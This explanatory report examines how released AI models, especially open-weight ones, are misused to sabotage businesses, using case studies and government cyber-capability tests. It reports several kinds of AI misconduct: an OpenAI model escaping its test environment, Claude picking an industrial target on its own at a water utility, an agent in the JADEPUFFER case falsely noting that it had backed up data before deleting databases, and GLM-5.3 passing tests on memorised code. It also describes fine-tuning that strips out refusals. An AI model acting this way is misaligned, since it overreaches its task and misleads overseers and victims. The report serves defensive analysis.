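# Preventing the use of released AI models to sabotage businesses

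## What does it mean to repurpose an AI model for sabotage?

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce text, code or other output on request. Businesses use these models to write software, answer customers and search their own records. Newer models also work as agents, which run commands and operate other programs with little supervision. Many of these skills are dual use, meaning they serve attackers as well as defenders. A model that finds flaws in a company's software for its engineers to fix will find the same flaws for an intruder, and a model that can manage a server can also erase it.

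Repurposing a model for sabotage means taking one built for ordinary work and using it to damage a business. Attackers may use the model as released, or first alter it so that it stops refusing certain requests or gets better at certain tasks. Open-weight models are the easiest to alter because anyone can download and modify them. By October 2026, whether companies should publish such models at all had become a public fight, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

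### What counts as sabotage

Sabotage of a business is deliberate damage to its property, its data or its ability to operate. Theft, espionage and fraud can cost a company just as much, but they usually leave it able to operate. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a Federal Reserve study of one very destructive attack, makes this distinction for data breaches, which can bring lawsuits and damage a firm's reputation but seldom interrupt its work.

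Criminal law separates the acts in a similar way. The Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on cybercrime, has separate offences for entering a computer system without right, damaging or deleting data, and seriously hindering a system's functioning, according to the paraphrase in Study Smart's *Cyberterrorism*, a set of student revision notes. US prosecutors who indicted six Russian military intelligence officers in 2020 charged intentional damage to protected computers separately from wire fraud and identity theft, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020). A single attack can involve all of these offences. For example, intruders who steal passwords in order to destroy a network commit both theft and sabotage.

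Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment for the key. Encrypting a company's files to stop it working is sabotage as well as extortion, because it deliberately damages the company's ability to operate, even if the attackers' motive is money. Liberty Street Economics' *Cyberattacks and Supply Chain Disruptions* (2021) describes two clear cases, in which ransomware halted operations for several days at Colonial Pipeline, which runs the largest US pipeline system for refined oil products, and at the meat company JBS. If a gang only copies files and threatens to publish them, the attack is not sabotage, because the victim can carry on working.

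The word "deliberate" also implies a person, so this report covers misuse, in which a person picks a victim and uses a model as the instrument. AvePoint's *Are Open-Weight AI Models a Cybersecurity Threat?* (2026), a software vendor's blog post, recounts how an OpenAI model broke out of the closed environment where OpenAI was testing it in July 2026. A model that causes damage unprompted is a problem of training and containment, with no saboteur to stop. A saboteur is still a saboteur if the software does more damage than intended, as happened in the costliest case on record, which involved no AI.

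### Two attacks as a measure of scale

On 27 June 2017, Russian military intelligence released the NotPetya malware to cripple Ukrainian organisations. It entered through an accounting program that many Ukrainian firms used for tax reporting, reached multinational companies through their Ukrainian subsidiaries, and then spread from network to network without human help. It looked like ransomware, but its makers had not designed it to keep track of decryption codes, so victims who paid could not recover their data. Crosignani and colleagues describe how the shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs over ten days, and how the drug maker Merck could not fill orders for vaccines. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a Pennsylvania hospital system lost the use of its surgery, radiology and cardiology computers for about a week.

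The usual estimate of the total is more than $10 billion. It comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, confirmed to Wired (reproduced in Xanni 2018). Bottom-up estimates help show how reliable that figure is. Crosignani and colleagues collected the losses that eight listed companies reported in filings and the press, from $15 million at the advertising group WPP to $670 million at Merck. These losses total about $1.8 billion. The researchers then compared the profits of the companies' customers with those of similar firms that none of the eight supplied, and estimated that the customers lost another $7.3 billion, a figure they call conservative.

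Those two sums total about $9.1 billion, even though the study left Ukraine out. Yet 80% of the damage was there, according to an estimate by the security company ESET reported in Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The White House figure may therefore be too low, if it was meant to include customers' losses at all. The smaller figures also disagree. The US indictment gives nearly $1 billion for three victims, while Merck and FedEx alone come to $1.07 billion in the economists' table. All these figures are reliable only as orders of magnitude.

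The second attack hit Jaguar Land Rover (JLR), a British carmaker owned by India's Tata group. On 2 September 2025, JLR announced in its *Statement on Cyber Incident* that it had shut down its systems to limit an intrusion, and that production and retail were severely disrupted. Its British factories normally build about 1,000 vehicles a day, but they built none until a phased restart began on 8 October. Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors* links the intrusion to Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters, a loose hacking collective.

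The £1.9 billion in that headline is an estimate of the cost to the whole British economy by the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit body of industry specialists. The Centre gives a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion and counted more than 5,000 affected organisations, many of them suppliers with few other customers. According to CIR Magazine's *JLR cyber attack may cost UK economy £1.9bn*, the Centre modelled lost output at about £108 million a week. It added recovery costs and the losses of suppliers and dealers.

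There are two reasons to treat this number with caution. First, insurers fund the Centre (Hallam, 2025, *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date*), and they have a commercial interest in how large such losses look. Second, the Centre published its estimate in October, while the factories were still restarting, and did not expect full recovery until January 2026 (BBC, *JLR hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history, say analysts*). Production was back to normal by mid-November, though JLR needed more time after that to get cars to buyers around the world (JLR, 2026).

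JLR (2025) recorded £196 million in direct costs of the incident for the quarter to September and a loss of £485 million before tax and exceptional items, against a profit of £398 million a year earlier. For the full year, the same measure of profit fell from £2.5 billion to £14 million. JLR (2026) also blames US tariffs, the Chinese market and the planned end of older Jaguar models for that drop, so the accounts alone cannot show how much of the fall the attackers caused.

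The JLR case also shows that an intruder may not need to reach factory equipment to stop production. Factories, pumps and power stations run on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Companies ideally keep these computers separate from the office systems that handle orders and email. Some attackers target the equipment directly. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the malware known as Industroyer and KillDisk each caused blackouts in Ukraine. At JLR, it was still unclear whether the intruders had reached operational technology when the Centre published its estimate, but the assembly lines stopped because the company had switched off the systems around them.

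Nobody has attributed either attack to AI. They are a baseline, the harm that skilled people could already do with conventional tools.

### Weights, refusals and copies

A model's behaviour depends on its weights. CFG's policy paper *Beyond the binary* describes these as the numerical parameters that capture what the model has learned. A large model has billions of them, and setting them through training is slow and expensive. The trained weights are stored as files, and anyone with the files and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

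Developers offer models in two main ways. A hosted model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, stays on its provider's computers, and customers reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the model's files. The people who download them range from individual programmers to companies and hospitals, according to the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*. They do so because they can adapt the model to their work and run it without sending their data to anyone else.

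People usually adapt a released model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a new and much smaller set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a general model on contracts. The firm would then have a modified copy, called a derivative model, which it could also publish. Fine-tuning costs a small fraction of what the original training cost.

Developers use the same technique to make models safer. They train the finished model on examples of harmful requests paired with refusals, until it declines such requests by itself. These refusals are stored in the model's weights, which anyone who downloads an open-weight model can change. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports that researchers at Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI tested 21 popular open-weight models and could defeat the built-in safeguards of every one.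 Providers of hosted models also run separate filters that check what users ask and what the model answers, but downloaded weights don't include these filters. Someone who runs a downloaded model can add filters, but a saboteur has no reason to.

### From developer to victim

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss shows how a model passes from one party to the next. In July 2025 the company delayed its release for more safety testing. Its staff fine-tuned the model under controlled conditions to perform malicious tasks, to see how dangerous a determined person could make it. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* recounts that they concluded it did not pose substantially greater danger than models already available, and OpenAI published the weights. At this first step the developer can see more than anyone will later, because it has the training data, the test results and the unreleased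 model. It can retrain the model, hold it back or offer it only as a hosted service. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot see who runs the model or what they ask it to do.

Most people download model files from a hosting site, the best known of which is Hugging Face. The site's operators can see the files, the account that uploaded them, the description and the number of downloads. They can remove a model or close an account, but they cannot see what happens on a downloader's machine, and removing a model's page does not delete copies that people have already made.

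Modifiers, the next group, change a released model and decide whether to publish their version. Transformer reports that hundreds of "abliterated" versions of gpt-oss have appeared since its release. Hobbyists use that word for copies that someone has altered so they no longer refuse requests. Modifiers know exactly what they changed, but many are not attackers themselves and will never learn who used their version. The NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, points out in a report on open models that modified versions are as easy to distribute as the originals.

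An attacker typically downloads a modified copy of a released model and runs it on a private computer, on rented machines or on somebody else's. A company that rents out computers knows who pays and how much computing they use, but usually not what they ask a model. Vicens reports in *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn* that researchers found thousands of servers running open models outside the controls of the big AI platforms. In hundreds of cases someone had removed the guardrails, and criminals could easily take over such servers. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the underlying difficulty is that oversight of open models relies on users being transparent, and malicious users will not be.

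The victim, at the end of the chain, sees only effects, such as unfamiliar logins, odd commands and files that no longer open. These traces rarely show whether a model helped, let alone which one. But the victim can take precautions that no one earlier in the chain can, such as keeping backups offline and separating networks so that one break-in does not spread. NotPetya cost WPP far less than it cost Merck, and Crosignani and colleagues say the damage was limited because WPP had never fully integrated its systems.

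### Why nobody can recall a downloaded model

If the attacker uses a hosted model instead, a single company controls most of this chain. Every request passes through the provider's computers, where it can be checked. *Media Monitor* notes that Anthropic automatically screens requests to its models for signs of hacking and can shut down accounts. The provider also controls every copy its customers use, so it can correct the model for everyone at once or switch it off. These controls help, but the provider sees only what a user asks and has to guess why. A request to find flaws in software looks much the same whether it comes from a defender or an intruder.

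Downloading a model makes a complete and independent copy. The developer can publish a safer version, delete the original or change the licence, but the attacker's copy will still work as before. Ordinary software has a milder form of this problem. Before the NotPetya attack, Microsoft had issued a fix for one of the flaws the malware exploited, but many firms had reportedly not installed it for fear of disrupting their other programs. Those firms wanted to be safe, whereas a saboteur who has a useful model has every reason to refuse a safer version.

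The two categories can overlap, because commercial platforms also run open-weight models for paying customers. These platforms can screen requests and block accounts just as the developer of a closed model can, but this only protects against attackers who use the platform. Others can download the same weights and run them unobserved, so the developer has full control only before publishing them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the open-weight model GLM-5.3, delayed releasing the weights in 2026 because of the model's hacking skills. The weights were available for anyone to download by October of that year.

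## Has AI been used to damage businesses or infrastructure?

AI has been used to damage businesses, but so far on a much smaller scale than NotPetya or the attack on JLR. In 2026 investigators described several intrusions in which an AI model wrote and ran much of the attacker's code, and in some of them the attackers encrypted or destroyed a victim's data. In the one case where the attacker tried to reach operational technology, they failed.

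In *3AM Hits European Schools*, a report for the security company Bitdefender, Baciu distinguishes three kinds of AI attack by what the model does. In an AI-generated attack, the model writes the malicious software. In an AI-assisted attack, human engineers build the tools and use AI to work faster. In an AI-operated attack, the model runs the intrusion itself, choosing commands, reading the results and adjusting. Most of the cases below are at least partly AI-operated, though people were always involved too.

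### Monterrey's water utility

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of official data and civilian records. In late February, the security company Gambit Security recovered a large collection of material from the campaign. One victim was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey metropolitan area, so Gambit brought in Dragos, an industrial security company. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 recovered files, most of them malicious scripts written by AI.

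The attacker used two families of hosted models. Anthropic's Claude was used to plan the intrusion, write the tools, and correct them based on what worked. OpenAI's GPT models were used to process the collected data and produce structured summaries in Spanish. The main program Claude wrote was 17,000 lines long and based entirely on publicly documented techniques. Dragos judges that the AI cut the time needed to build the tools from days or weeks to hours.

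In January 2026, the attacker got into the utility's business network and told Claude to survey it. Claude found a server that passes data between industrial equipment and office systems. Although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in operational technology and had told Claude nothing about it, Claude identified the server as a possible route to the utility's industrial systems, rated it a valuable target and looked for a way in. It studied the manufacturer's documentation and ran a large automated attempt to guess the password. The attempt failed, and Dragos found no further evidence that the attacker had breached the operational technology.

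By the definition used earlier, this was theft, with an attempt to reach systems where sabotage would have been possible. It is worrying that the model supplied knowledge the attacker seems to have lacked. Dragos says the model identified the industrial link within hours of the break-in, which would normally take a person considerably longer. But a password was enough to stop the attempt. The attacker was also not a beginner, since Cybersecurity Dive reports that Gambit found several of the Mexican victims had been hacked manually.

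Dragos says that it does not currently see autonomous AI attacks disrupting infrastructure, and that today's models offer attackers no new capabilities specific to industrial systems. The company sells monitoring for industrial networks and concludes that industrial firms need more of it. Because Dragos has an interest in alarming its customers, it has little reason to make these statements about AI unless it believes them.

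### JADEPUFFER

The clearest case of destruction is a ransomware attack from late June 2026. In *JADEPUFFER*, written for the cloud-security company Sysdig, Clark (2026) named the attacker and called this the first documented ransomware attack that a language model carried out from start to finish.

The AI agent entered an internet-facing server through a flaw that had been public for more than a year. It searched the server for passwords, then attacked its real target, a separate database server that a business was using in production. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and then deleted entire databases. It left a ransom note, but it had displayed the encryption key only once and never saved or sent it, so the victim could not recover the records even by paying, much as with NotPetya. The agent claimed in its notes that it had first copied the data elsewhere,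 but Clark found no evidence of a copy.

Sysdig never saw the model itself, so it inferred the use of AI from the attacker's behavior. The agent issued more than 600 distinct pieces of code in a short time. Many contained plain-language comments explaining its reasoning, such as which databases were most valuable, and people rarely annotate code they will use only once. When a login failed, the agent worked out the cause and issued a 15-line correction within 31 seconds. It also responded to text planted on the server in a way that made sense only if it had understood the text.

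A fourth clue, the Bitcoin address in the ransom note, is ambiguous. The address appears as an example in Bitcoin's developer documentation, so a model could have reproduced it from its training data. If so, the ransom would have gone to a stranger. But the address is also a live account that has received about 46 bitcoin in total, and the attacker may own it. Clark does not say which explanation is right.

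"End to end" overstates how much the agent did alone. In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Clark explains that a person set up the operation, provided its servers and chose the victim. The agent also logged in to the database with an administrator's password that Sysdig never saw it steal, so somebody had probably obtained it beforehand. *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026), from the security company Expel, is more sceptical and argues that a human directed the attack and did not look skilled. The loss of the encryption key fits that view, because it defeats the purpose of extortion. It would make no difference to a saboteur, because the victim still lost the data.

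Nobody outside the operation knows which model ran it. CyberScoop reports evidence of several models, but this seems to rest on the agent's search of the victim's machine for access keys to services from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google. That search does not show which model ran the agent. It could have been a hosted model or an open-weight one.

In July the same operator returned to the same entry server with new ransomware. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reports that the ransomware targets about 180 file types, including nearly every common format for storing AI models and their training data. In under five and a half minutes, the agent wrote and corrected a series of scripts to get the ransomware out of the restricted environment it had landed in. Clark estimates that rebuilding one fine-tuned model would cost a company $75,000 to $500,000, and more if it had also lost the training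 data.

Clark's technical analysis suggests that the new JadePuffer ransomware is closer to ordinary extortion, although Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* repeats Sysdig's description of it as a means of destroying models. Unlike the June version, the new ransomware keeps the encryption key in a form that the operator can recover, so a victim who paid might get the files back. The cost figures are estimates of the damage such an attack could do, and no company has reported losing that much to it.

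The entry server may have been a decoy that researchers set up to observe attackers, not a company's machine. Clark says that a stolen file landed "inside the jail" and that Sysdig logged it as a captured artefact. The server also contained planted text, and it still had the same vulnerability when the attacker returned after Sysdig had published its findings. If it was a decoy, the July campaign showed what the operator wanted to do but harmed no business. The database server in the June attack was a separate machine, which Sysdig describes as a real production system. Its owner has not been named, and Sysdig's account of the damage is based on commands it captured at the entry server.

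### Ransomware crews who left their servers open

Many ransomware gangs work through affiliates, who break into companies using the gang's software and share the ransom with the gang. In October and November 2026, researchers found servers that several affiliates had left open to the internet. The servers contain the attackers' own files and instructions to AI, so they provide more direct evidence than JADEPUFFER's behaviour.

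The security company SOCRadar found seven servers linked to affiliates of two ransomware gangs, INC and The Gentlemen. *INC and The Gentlemen Ransomware Affiliates Expose 8,257 AI Messages* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the servers held stolen passwords, 46 versions of the software that encrypts victims' files, and conversations with AI models, totalling 8,257 messages from 133 working sessions. According to The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026), a human operator wrote instructions for each victim and reviewed every step, while commercial hosted models carried out the intrusions.

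SOCRadar estimates that the group targeted 62 organisations, but that figure does not measure how many lost data or had their systems encrypted. The affiliates' most effective method was an old one, exploiting reused passwords. In one case, a single reused password gave them control of a victim's remote access, servers, backups and security systems. According to their logs, they had mixed results when they tried to get past large companies' security software.

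In November, the security company CloudSEK found another open server, which belonged to an affiliate of the Rhysida gang. IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) summarises CloudSEK's findings. The operator used an AI coding agent for reconnaissance and for building tools. The agent also kept notes on each victim so that a new session could continue where the last had stopped. A person set the targets and approved sensitive actions, such as trying stolen passwords. The summary does not identify the model behind the agent.

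Most of what this operator tried failed. The operator scanned hundreds of thousands of British web addresses for one flaw without a confirmed hit, never found a target for an exploit of another flaw, and tried several rounds of password guessing without success. The operator did get in through leaked passwords, a default password at a forestry company, and an analytics program that its users had not updated. That program gave the operator access to identity, tax and bank records at an Asian logistics company. Once inside a company's network, the operator routinely sabotaged it by switching off protections, deleting backups and then encrypting files.

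IntelFusions concludes that the agent mainly reduced the effort needed to keep trying. That could still matter a great deal, because an attacker who succeeds once in a thousand attempts is a small problem if each attempt takes a day of skilled work, but a large one if an agent can make the attempts overnight. However, we can't determine from either set of servers how many victims AI added, because we don't know how the same people would have done without it.

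The use of AI in ransomware attacks is spreading, at least among the affiliates whom researchers have caught. Marchive (2026), in *Ransomware : un affidé Rhysida s'est également mis à l'IA*, notes that the number of ransomware brands with affiliates who use AI to conduct attacks keeps growing. That number doesn't show how many attacks involve AI, because a single affiliate is enough to add a brand to the count.

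### The 3AM attack on British schools

From 10 to 19 September 2026, an affiliate of the 3AM ransomware gang attacked a group of British schools that shared an IT estate. *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise* (Coker, 2026) reports that the attackers copied 40 financial files, reached 50 machines and encrypted 37 of them. Bitdefender's investigators could not establish how the attackers first got in. This is one of the few AI-related cases with a definite count of damaged machines, although the victims were schools rather than businesses.

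The evidence that the attackers used AI comes mostly from timing. When a command failed, they sent a revised one 40 to 101 seconds later, whether they had changed one detail or rewritten the whole command. A person would probably need longer for a rewrite. But the attackers took minutes to move on to a new task, and some simpler commands came two to sixteen minutes apart. Baciu interprets this as a person choosing the next task while a model handled the retries. He also found a mistake typical of AI. An instruction to the schools' backup software did not match the manufacturer's manual, as if the writer had worked from memory.

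On the last day, the attackers linked the schools' separate networks and spread their access across them in about three hours. Baciu thinks this repetitive configuration work suits a model well, but he labels that "interpretation and not a finding". Bitdefender never had access to the attackers' machine, so it does not know which model they used or where it ran. It also cannot rule out that a person was copying commands between a chatbot and the schools' network.

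Apart from the encryption software, almost everything the attackers used was already on the schools' computers or publicly available. Bitdefender told Coker that the attackers already had the skill and money the operation required. They could therefore probably have done the same damage without AI, only more slowly. Bitdefender expects such hybrid attacks to become more common in 2027 because they make economic sense for attackers.

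### Chatbots and two bombings

Two physical attacks on business premises in 2025 also involved chatbots, in a much simpler way. On 1 January, US Army soldier Matthew Livelsberger shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck as it exploded outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. The explosion injured seven people but did little damage to the hotel.

Six days later the Las Vegas police said that he had used ChatGPT while planning the attack, asking about explosives, ammunition and the law on fireworks. Sheriff Kevin McMahill said it was the first US case he knew of in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build such a device. OpenAI responded that the chatbot had given the attacker information already public on the internet, along with warnings against harmful or illegal activity.

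On 17 May Guy Edward Bartkus set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him, injured four other people and wrecked part of the building. US prosecutors later charged another man, Daniel Park, with supplying Bartkus with material for explosives. In the court papers, the FBI said that records from an AI chat application, which it did not name, showed Bartkus researching how to make powerful explosions.

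In both cases, investigators examined the attacker's records and found good evidence that he had asked a chatbot for help. The evidence did not show that he needed the answers. According to OpenAI, Livelsberger could have found his elsewhere, and Bartkus allegedly had a human supplier. Neither man is known to have altered a model or removed its safeguards. The cases show that people planning physical attacks consult chatbots, but they are weak evidence that a chatbot made either attack possible.

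### Attempts to count AI attacks

Individual cases cannot show how common this kind of misuse is, but providers of hosted models can see more of it. In a 2026 study of accounts it had banned or flagged for malicious activity, Anthropic found that the share of medium- and high-risk actors rose from 33% to 56%.

This suggests that the people Anthropic catches are becoming more dangerous, but the risky share would also rise if the company simply flagged fewer low-risk accounts. For example, if it flagged 33 risky accounts and 67 low-risk ones in one period, then 33 and 26 in the next, the risky share would rise from 33% to 56%. The share also depends on how Anthropic rates risk and which users it detects. Because the ratings describe what a user might do, they don't measure how many victims suffered damage. The study also covers only Anthropic's own customers, so it leaves out anyone who runs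 an open-weight model on a private machine.

A far broader claim is that AI is linked to 84% of ransomware attacks. "Linked" could cover anything from a chatbot that corrects the spelling in a fraudulent email to an agent that deletes databases. A reliable count would need evidence of the tools used in each attack, which investigators rarely have. Bitdefender studied the 3AM attack closely and still could only infer that a model was involved. A percentage for ransomware as a whole is almost certainly based on something less reliable, such as a survey or assumptions about which gangs use AI.

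*Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a 2025 working paper from researchers at MIT Sloan and the company Safe Security, had earlier estimated that about 80% of ransomware attacks used AI, based on some 2,800 incidents. It counted attacks by gangs that it classed as AI users, not attacks in which AI use was found. Security researchers objected that there was no evidence that many of those gangs used AI, and MIT took the paper down. Unless the 84% figure comes from evidence about individual attacks, it has the same weakness and should not be used to measure the threat.

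The number is also easy to confuse with a more reliable one from Bitdefender, which studied about 700,000 security incidents and found that 84% of the serious attacks used legitimate programs already on the victim's computers. Baciu cites that result because the 3AM attackers also used such programs, but it doesn't measure AI use.

### Who did the investigating, and what they could not see

Nearly all the evidence on AI-run intrusions comes from companies that sell protection against them. Bitdefender advises schools and businesses to put security software on every machine, and Sysdig recommends the kind of monitoring it sells. Companies also benefit commercially from finding the "first" case of something, which may be why Sysdig described JADEPUFFER in stronger terms than its own evidence supported. The public account of each intrusion depends largely on a single company's reading of the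 evidence, except at Monterrey, where Gambit and Dragos worked together.

Two companies looking at the same evidence may disagree about who ran an attack. On 25 November the security company Hunt.io attributed a set of servers to a Chinese-speaking crew using tools written by Russians. CloudSEK found that the Rhysida affiliate it was investigating used some of the same servers, but argued from Russian-language notes that the operator spoke Russian. Investigators' judgements about how much of an attack a model carried out deserve similar caution.

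The reports are still worth considering because their more specific findings, such as the timing of commands or the number of encrypted machines, are detailed enough for other specialists to challenge. Several of the companies also published facts that made their stories less dramatic, including the failed login at Monterrey and the Rhysida operator's long list of dead ends.

There could also be much more AI-assisted damage than anyone has documented. Researchers learned about the INC, Gentlemen and Rhysida affiliates because they had left their servers open. More careful attackers would not have appeared in these reports, and victims seldom publish what they find. However, no one has yet traced anything on the scale of the JLR shutdown to a model.

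The largest gap in the evidence on open-weight models is that investigators often cannot tell which model an attacker used. They identified Claude and GPT at Monterrey and found evidence of commercial hosted models on the servers of the INC and Gentlemen affiliates, but they could not identify the model in the JADEPUFFER or 3AM attacks. Hosted models account for most of the intrusions in which the model is known, but this does not mean that attackers prefer them, because the use of a downloaded model is harder to trace.

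There are some signs that criminals are using open-weight models. Ransom-ISAC's *the gentlemen leak analysis* examines internal messages from The Gentlemen, a criminal gang, that leaked in May 2026. In April, members had shared an "uncensored" version of Qwen, apparently a derivative of the open-weight models that the Chinese company Alibaba publishes. They also rented computing power that month to analyse data. The messages do not link the altered model to damage at any particular company. Security Affairs' *Infostealers, AI, and a 90% Affiliate Cut Fuel The Gentlemen group’s Rise* calls the gang one of the clearer documented cases of criminals using language models in their daily work. In a separate case, an attacker turned to a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, after hosted models refused the attacker's requests.

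## How capable of attack are the models anyone can download?

By the end of 2026, the best open-weight models could take over a small simulated company network without human help, using a few dozen dollars' worth of computing. The best hosted models had reached that level some months earlier and had since moved further ahead. These findings come from controlled tests, where the model used is known, unlike in most investigations of real attacks. But the tests leave out much of what a real attacker faces.

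### What the tests measure

To break into software, an attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit, a working method of using that flaw to control a system or access its data. The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed about fifteen security tests in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found that most measure exploit building.

Tests of flaw-finding are harder to trust, because a model may have seen the code before. The security firm Irregular gave GLM-5.3, the Chinese open-weight model, open-source programs with deliberately planted flaws. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model had memorized in training contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model could not rely on memorized code in this way to find flaws in a company's private software.

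Several of the results below come from ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A model receives a description of each flaw and earns credit for every stage of an exploit it completes. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, in which the attacker can make the target run any instructions. A model can therefore earn a respectable score without finishing any exploit. Even a finished exploit works only inside the browser's sandbox, which keeps web pages away from the rest of the computer.

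Cyber ranges test a whole attack instead of one step. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, built a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to complete 32 steps in sequence. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish. AISI also uses 70 shorter tasks, which range from those suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge to those suited to a specialist with at least ten years' experience.

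### What the tests leave out

AISI acknowledges that its simulated networks have lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that models aren't penalized for setting off alerts. In a real company, an employee might notice a strange login and disconnect the machine. The Last Ones also contains a route that its designers put there for the attacker to find, but a real network may not have an easy route.

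The ranges also start with the attacker already inside the network. A real attacker first has to get in, though the ransomware affiliates described in the last section often did so with a reused or leaked password. But a simulated company has no staff to deceive, so the tests also leave out an opportunity that a real attacker would have.

For sabotage, the most important omission is that nobody scores how much a model could destroy once it has completed a range, which it does by reaching a goal such as control of the whole network. Someone who controls a company's servers needs little extra skill to encrypt them, as the Rhysida affiliate did routinely. But the harm to the victim depends on its backups and on how long it can operate without its computers. Completing a range is therefore evidence that a model can get a saboteur into a position to do damage, but it is weak evidence of how bad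 the damage would be.

Some features of the tests make open-weight models look weaker than they are. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of them and says it probably underestimated their abilities slightly. When a model stalls partway through a range, AISI also cannot tell whether the model lacked the security knowledge for the next step or lost track of a long task. A saboteur could fix the second problem by supervising the model, but the tests do not allow supervision.

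Safeguards make it harder to compare open-weight models with hosted ones. Testers usually switch off a hosted model's safeguards to measure the most it can do, so its scores do not reflect what an ordinary customer gets. They usually test open-weight models as released, so those scores reflect what anyone can get, and an attacker who alters the model may do better.

### How many months behind?

AISI measures how far open-weight models trail hosted ones by finding an older hosted model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one and counting the months between their releases. Open-weight models released from January to September 2025 trailed by 6 to 10 months. In July 2026, AISI put the gap at 4 to 7 months.

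The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), came to a similar view in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which compared the open-weight model with earlier hosted ones. NIST later estimated that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was about four months behind leading US systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

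| Open-weight model | Comparable hosted model | Gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months | Short tasks, AISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months | Short tasks, AISI; overall cyber skill, CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months | The Last Ones, AISI |
| GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Leading US systems | About 4 months | NIST estimate, AsiaOne |
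| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | About 4 months | Three newer ranges, AISI |

Downloadable models trail hosted ones by more on long attacks than on short tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a leading hosted model on the short tasks. But on The Last Ones, one of AISI's ranges for testing long attacks, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best models at hacking. AISI considers its range results weaker evidence than its task results because it has far fewer ranges than tasks.

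A gap of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability when hosted models improve quickly. That happened in spring 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered so capable at hacking that it offered the model only to selected defenders. Epoch AI combined the security tests into an index and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a margin of error from 3 to 13 months. In July, AISI warned that its figure could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would make the same jump. By autumn, at least two open-weight models had largely done so.

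### Kimi K3 in July

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI tested the model together between those dates. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the leading hosted models, though better than GLM-5.2.

On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the top US models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 did not complete an exploit, meaning arbitrary code execution, for any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models completed 20 on average. Kimi K3's score came entirely from partial progress, which would be of limited use to an attacker who could not finish the exploit.

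The range results were less reassuring, because Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts. On average it reached step 17, against 28.5 for the strongest US models and 11 for GLM-5.2. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to.

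Hosted models had reached this point only in the spring. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed with 2 of 10. By August, the best publicly released hosted models completed it in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts. Even one success in ten could be enough for an attacker with many possible victims.

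Tests by the firm Irregular had similar results. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes Kimi K3 as substantially more reliable on long attacks than the open-weight models the firm had tested before. But on a harder set of challenges, Kimi K3 made progress without producing any verified solutions.

### GLM-5.3 in September and October

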